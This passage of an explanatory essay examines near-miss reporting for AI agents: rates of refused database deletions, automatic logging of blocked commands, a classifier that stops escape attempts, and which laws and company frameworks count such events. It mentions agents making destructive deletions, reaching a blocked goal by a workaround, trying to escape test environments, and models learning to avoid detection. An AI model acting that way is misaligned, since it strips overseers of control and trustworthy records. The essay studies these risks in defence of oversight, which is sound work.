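Dividing the 12 blocked commands by the 4,000 runs gives a rate of 0.3%. With only 12 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.16% and 0.52%. Suppose another company also makes 4,000 such runs a month, but one in 20 of its accounts lacks the restriction. It should expect 4,000 × 0.003 × 0.05 = 0.6 deletions a month, or about seven a year. This assumes that agents attempt deletions equally often on both kinds of account. A team that grants excessive permissions may also write vaguer requests, which would make the true figure higher.

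### Recording blocked commands automatically

Software can record a refused command even if nobody admits a mistake. The database already returns an error, and the scaffold can save that error with the surrounding log and count every run. Anthropic now has a classifier that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

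A blocked action isn't always a near miss. An agent might try to open a file it doesn't need, receive an error and continue harmlessly. Developers could run a blocked command on an isolated copy of the system to see what it would have destroyed. If a classifier ends the task, they can't see whether the agent would have tried another route, but they could resume the run from a snapshot in an isolated environment to find out.

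Automatic capture misses anything the software permits. If an agent has full access to the live database, a deletion it makes appears as a successful command. In the link-shortener case in Anthropic's report, a system that records only refusals could log the blocked request but not the workaround that succeeded. The false tip would have looked like an ordinary form submission on Anthropic's side, because someone else's safeguard stopped it.

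Near-miss reporting that relies on safeguards being triggered misses cases where only luck prevented harm. An agent might delete the wrong table, which happened to be empty, or send a payment to an account that had closed. The first case triggers no safeguard, and the second may appear only in a bank's records. Checking sampled runs against outside records would catch some of these events, and companies could also make it easy for users to report odd results.

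### Which rules count near misses

Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for reporting near misses involving AI, although other high-risk fields collect them routinely. Definitions differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. Dixon and Frase (2025), whom Sidhu and colleagues cite, propose mandatory reporting and use "AI incident" for both harmful events and near misses, whereas the laws mostly require harm.

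Companies can set wider reporting rules for themselves. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. The framework covers unauthorized actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI is also introducing a process for reporting safety issues internally.

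The table applies each set of rules to the invented deletion that the database refused.

| Rules | Would the refused deletion count? |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Probably not. Near harms count, but editors normally leave out dangers that a safeguard stopped as designed |
| OECD | As a hazard, and only if the news covers it |
| Dixon and Frase's proposal | Yes, as a near miss |
| EU AI Act | No, because nobody suffered harm |
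| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No. Their one category without actual harm covers a model deceiving its developer |
| OpenAI's framework | Only if an OpenAI model acted without authorization |

Of the rules now in use, OpenAI's framework comes closest to covering near misses. But like METR's list, it favors cases where the model misbehaved, so a record built from such reports would still understate the role of misconfiguration.

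### Cost, flooding and gaming

Even aviation's system has struggled to process its reports. InvestigateWest reported in an older article that ASRS funding had not risen since 1997, and that about ten part-time experts reviewed every report but fully processed only 20%. Agents could produce far more reports. If 2% of a million runs a year contain a refused command, and a person needs ten minutes to read each case, reading them all would take about 3,300 hours, nearly two full-time jobs. Sidhu and colleagues warn that high volumes of alerts already place a heavy burden on the people who check them.

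A company could keep a basic record of every refusal but read only the severe ones and a random sample of 400 from the rest. Reading the sample would take about 67 hours and would usually be enough to estimate a cause's share to within five percentage points. Grouping identical failures would save more time, as long as the company records how many are in each group. The sample might still miss rare causes, so the objection is partly right, but it doesn't justify recording nothing.

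Gaming the counts is harder to prevent. If regulators or customers treated a low number of blocked commands as a sign of safety, a company could improve its score by giving its agents broader permissions. The database would then block fewer commands, and agents would delete more tables. Training a model to trigger fewer classifier alerts could also teach it to avoid detection. Near-miss counts are therefore a poor basis for ranking companies, at least without an independent check of permissions and a sample of successful runs.

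If reporting protects companies from penalties, one might file a report just to escape punishment. The aviation rules limit this by excluding deliberate violations and accidents, and a reporting system for AI agents could exclude reckless deployments and events that caused serious harm. Confidentiality would be harder to copy. Thousands of pilots could have written an anonymous report about a confusing chart, but only a few companies develop the most capable models, and the exact model and scaffold versions that investigators need could identify the company. An intermediary could keep the full logs private and publish only the type of safeguard, the suspected cause and the number of runs. Outsiders would then have to trust the intermediary's reading of the evidence, so it would need to be independent of both the companies and the regulators who might punish them.
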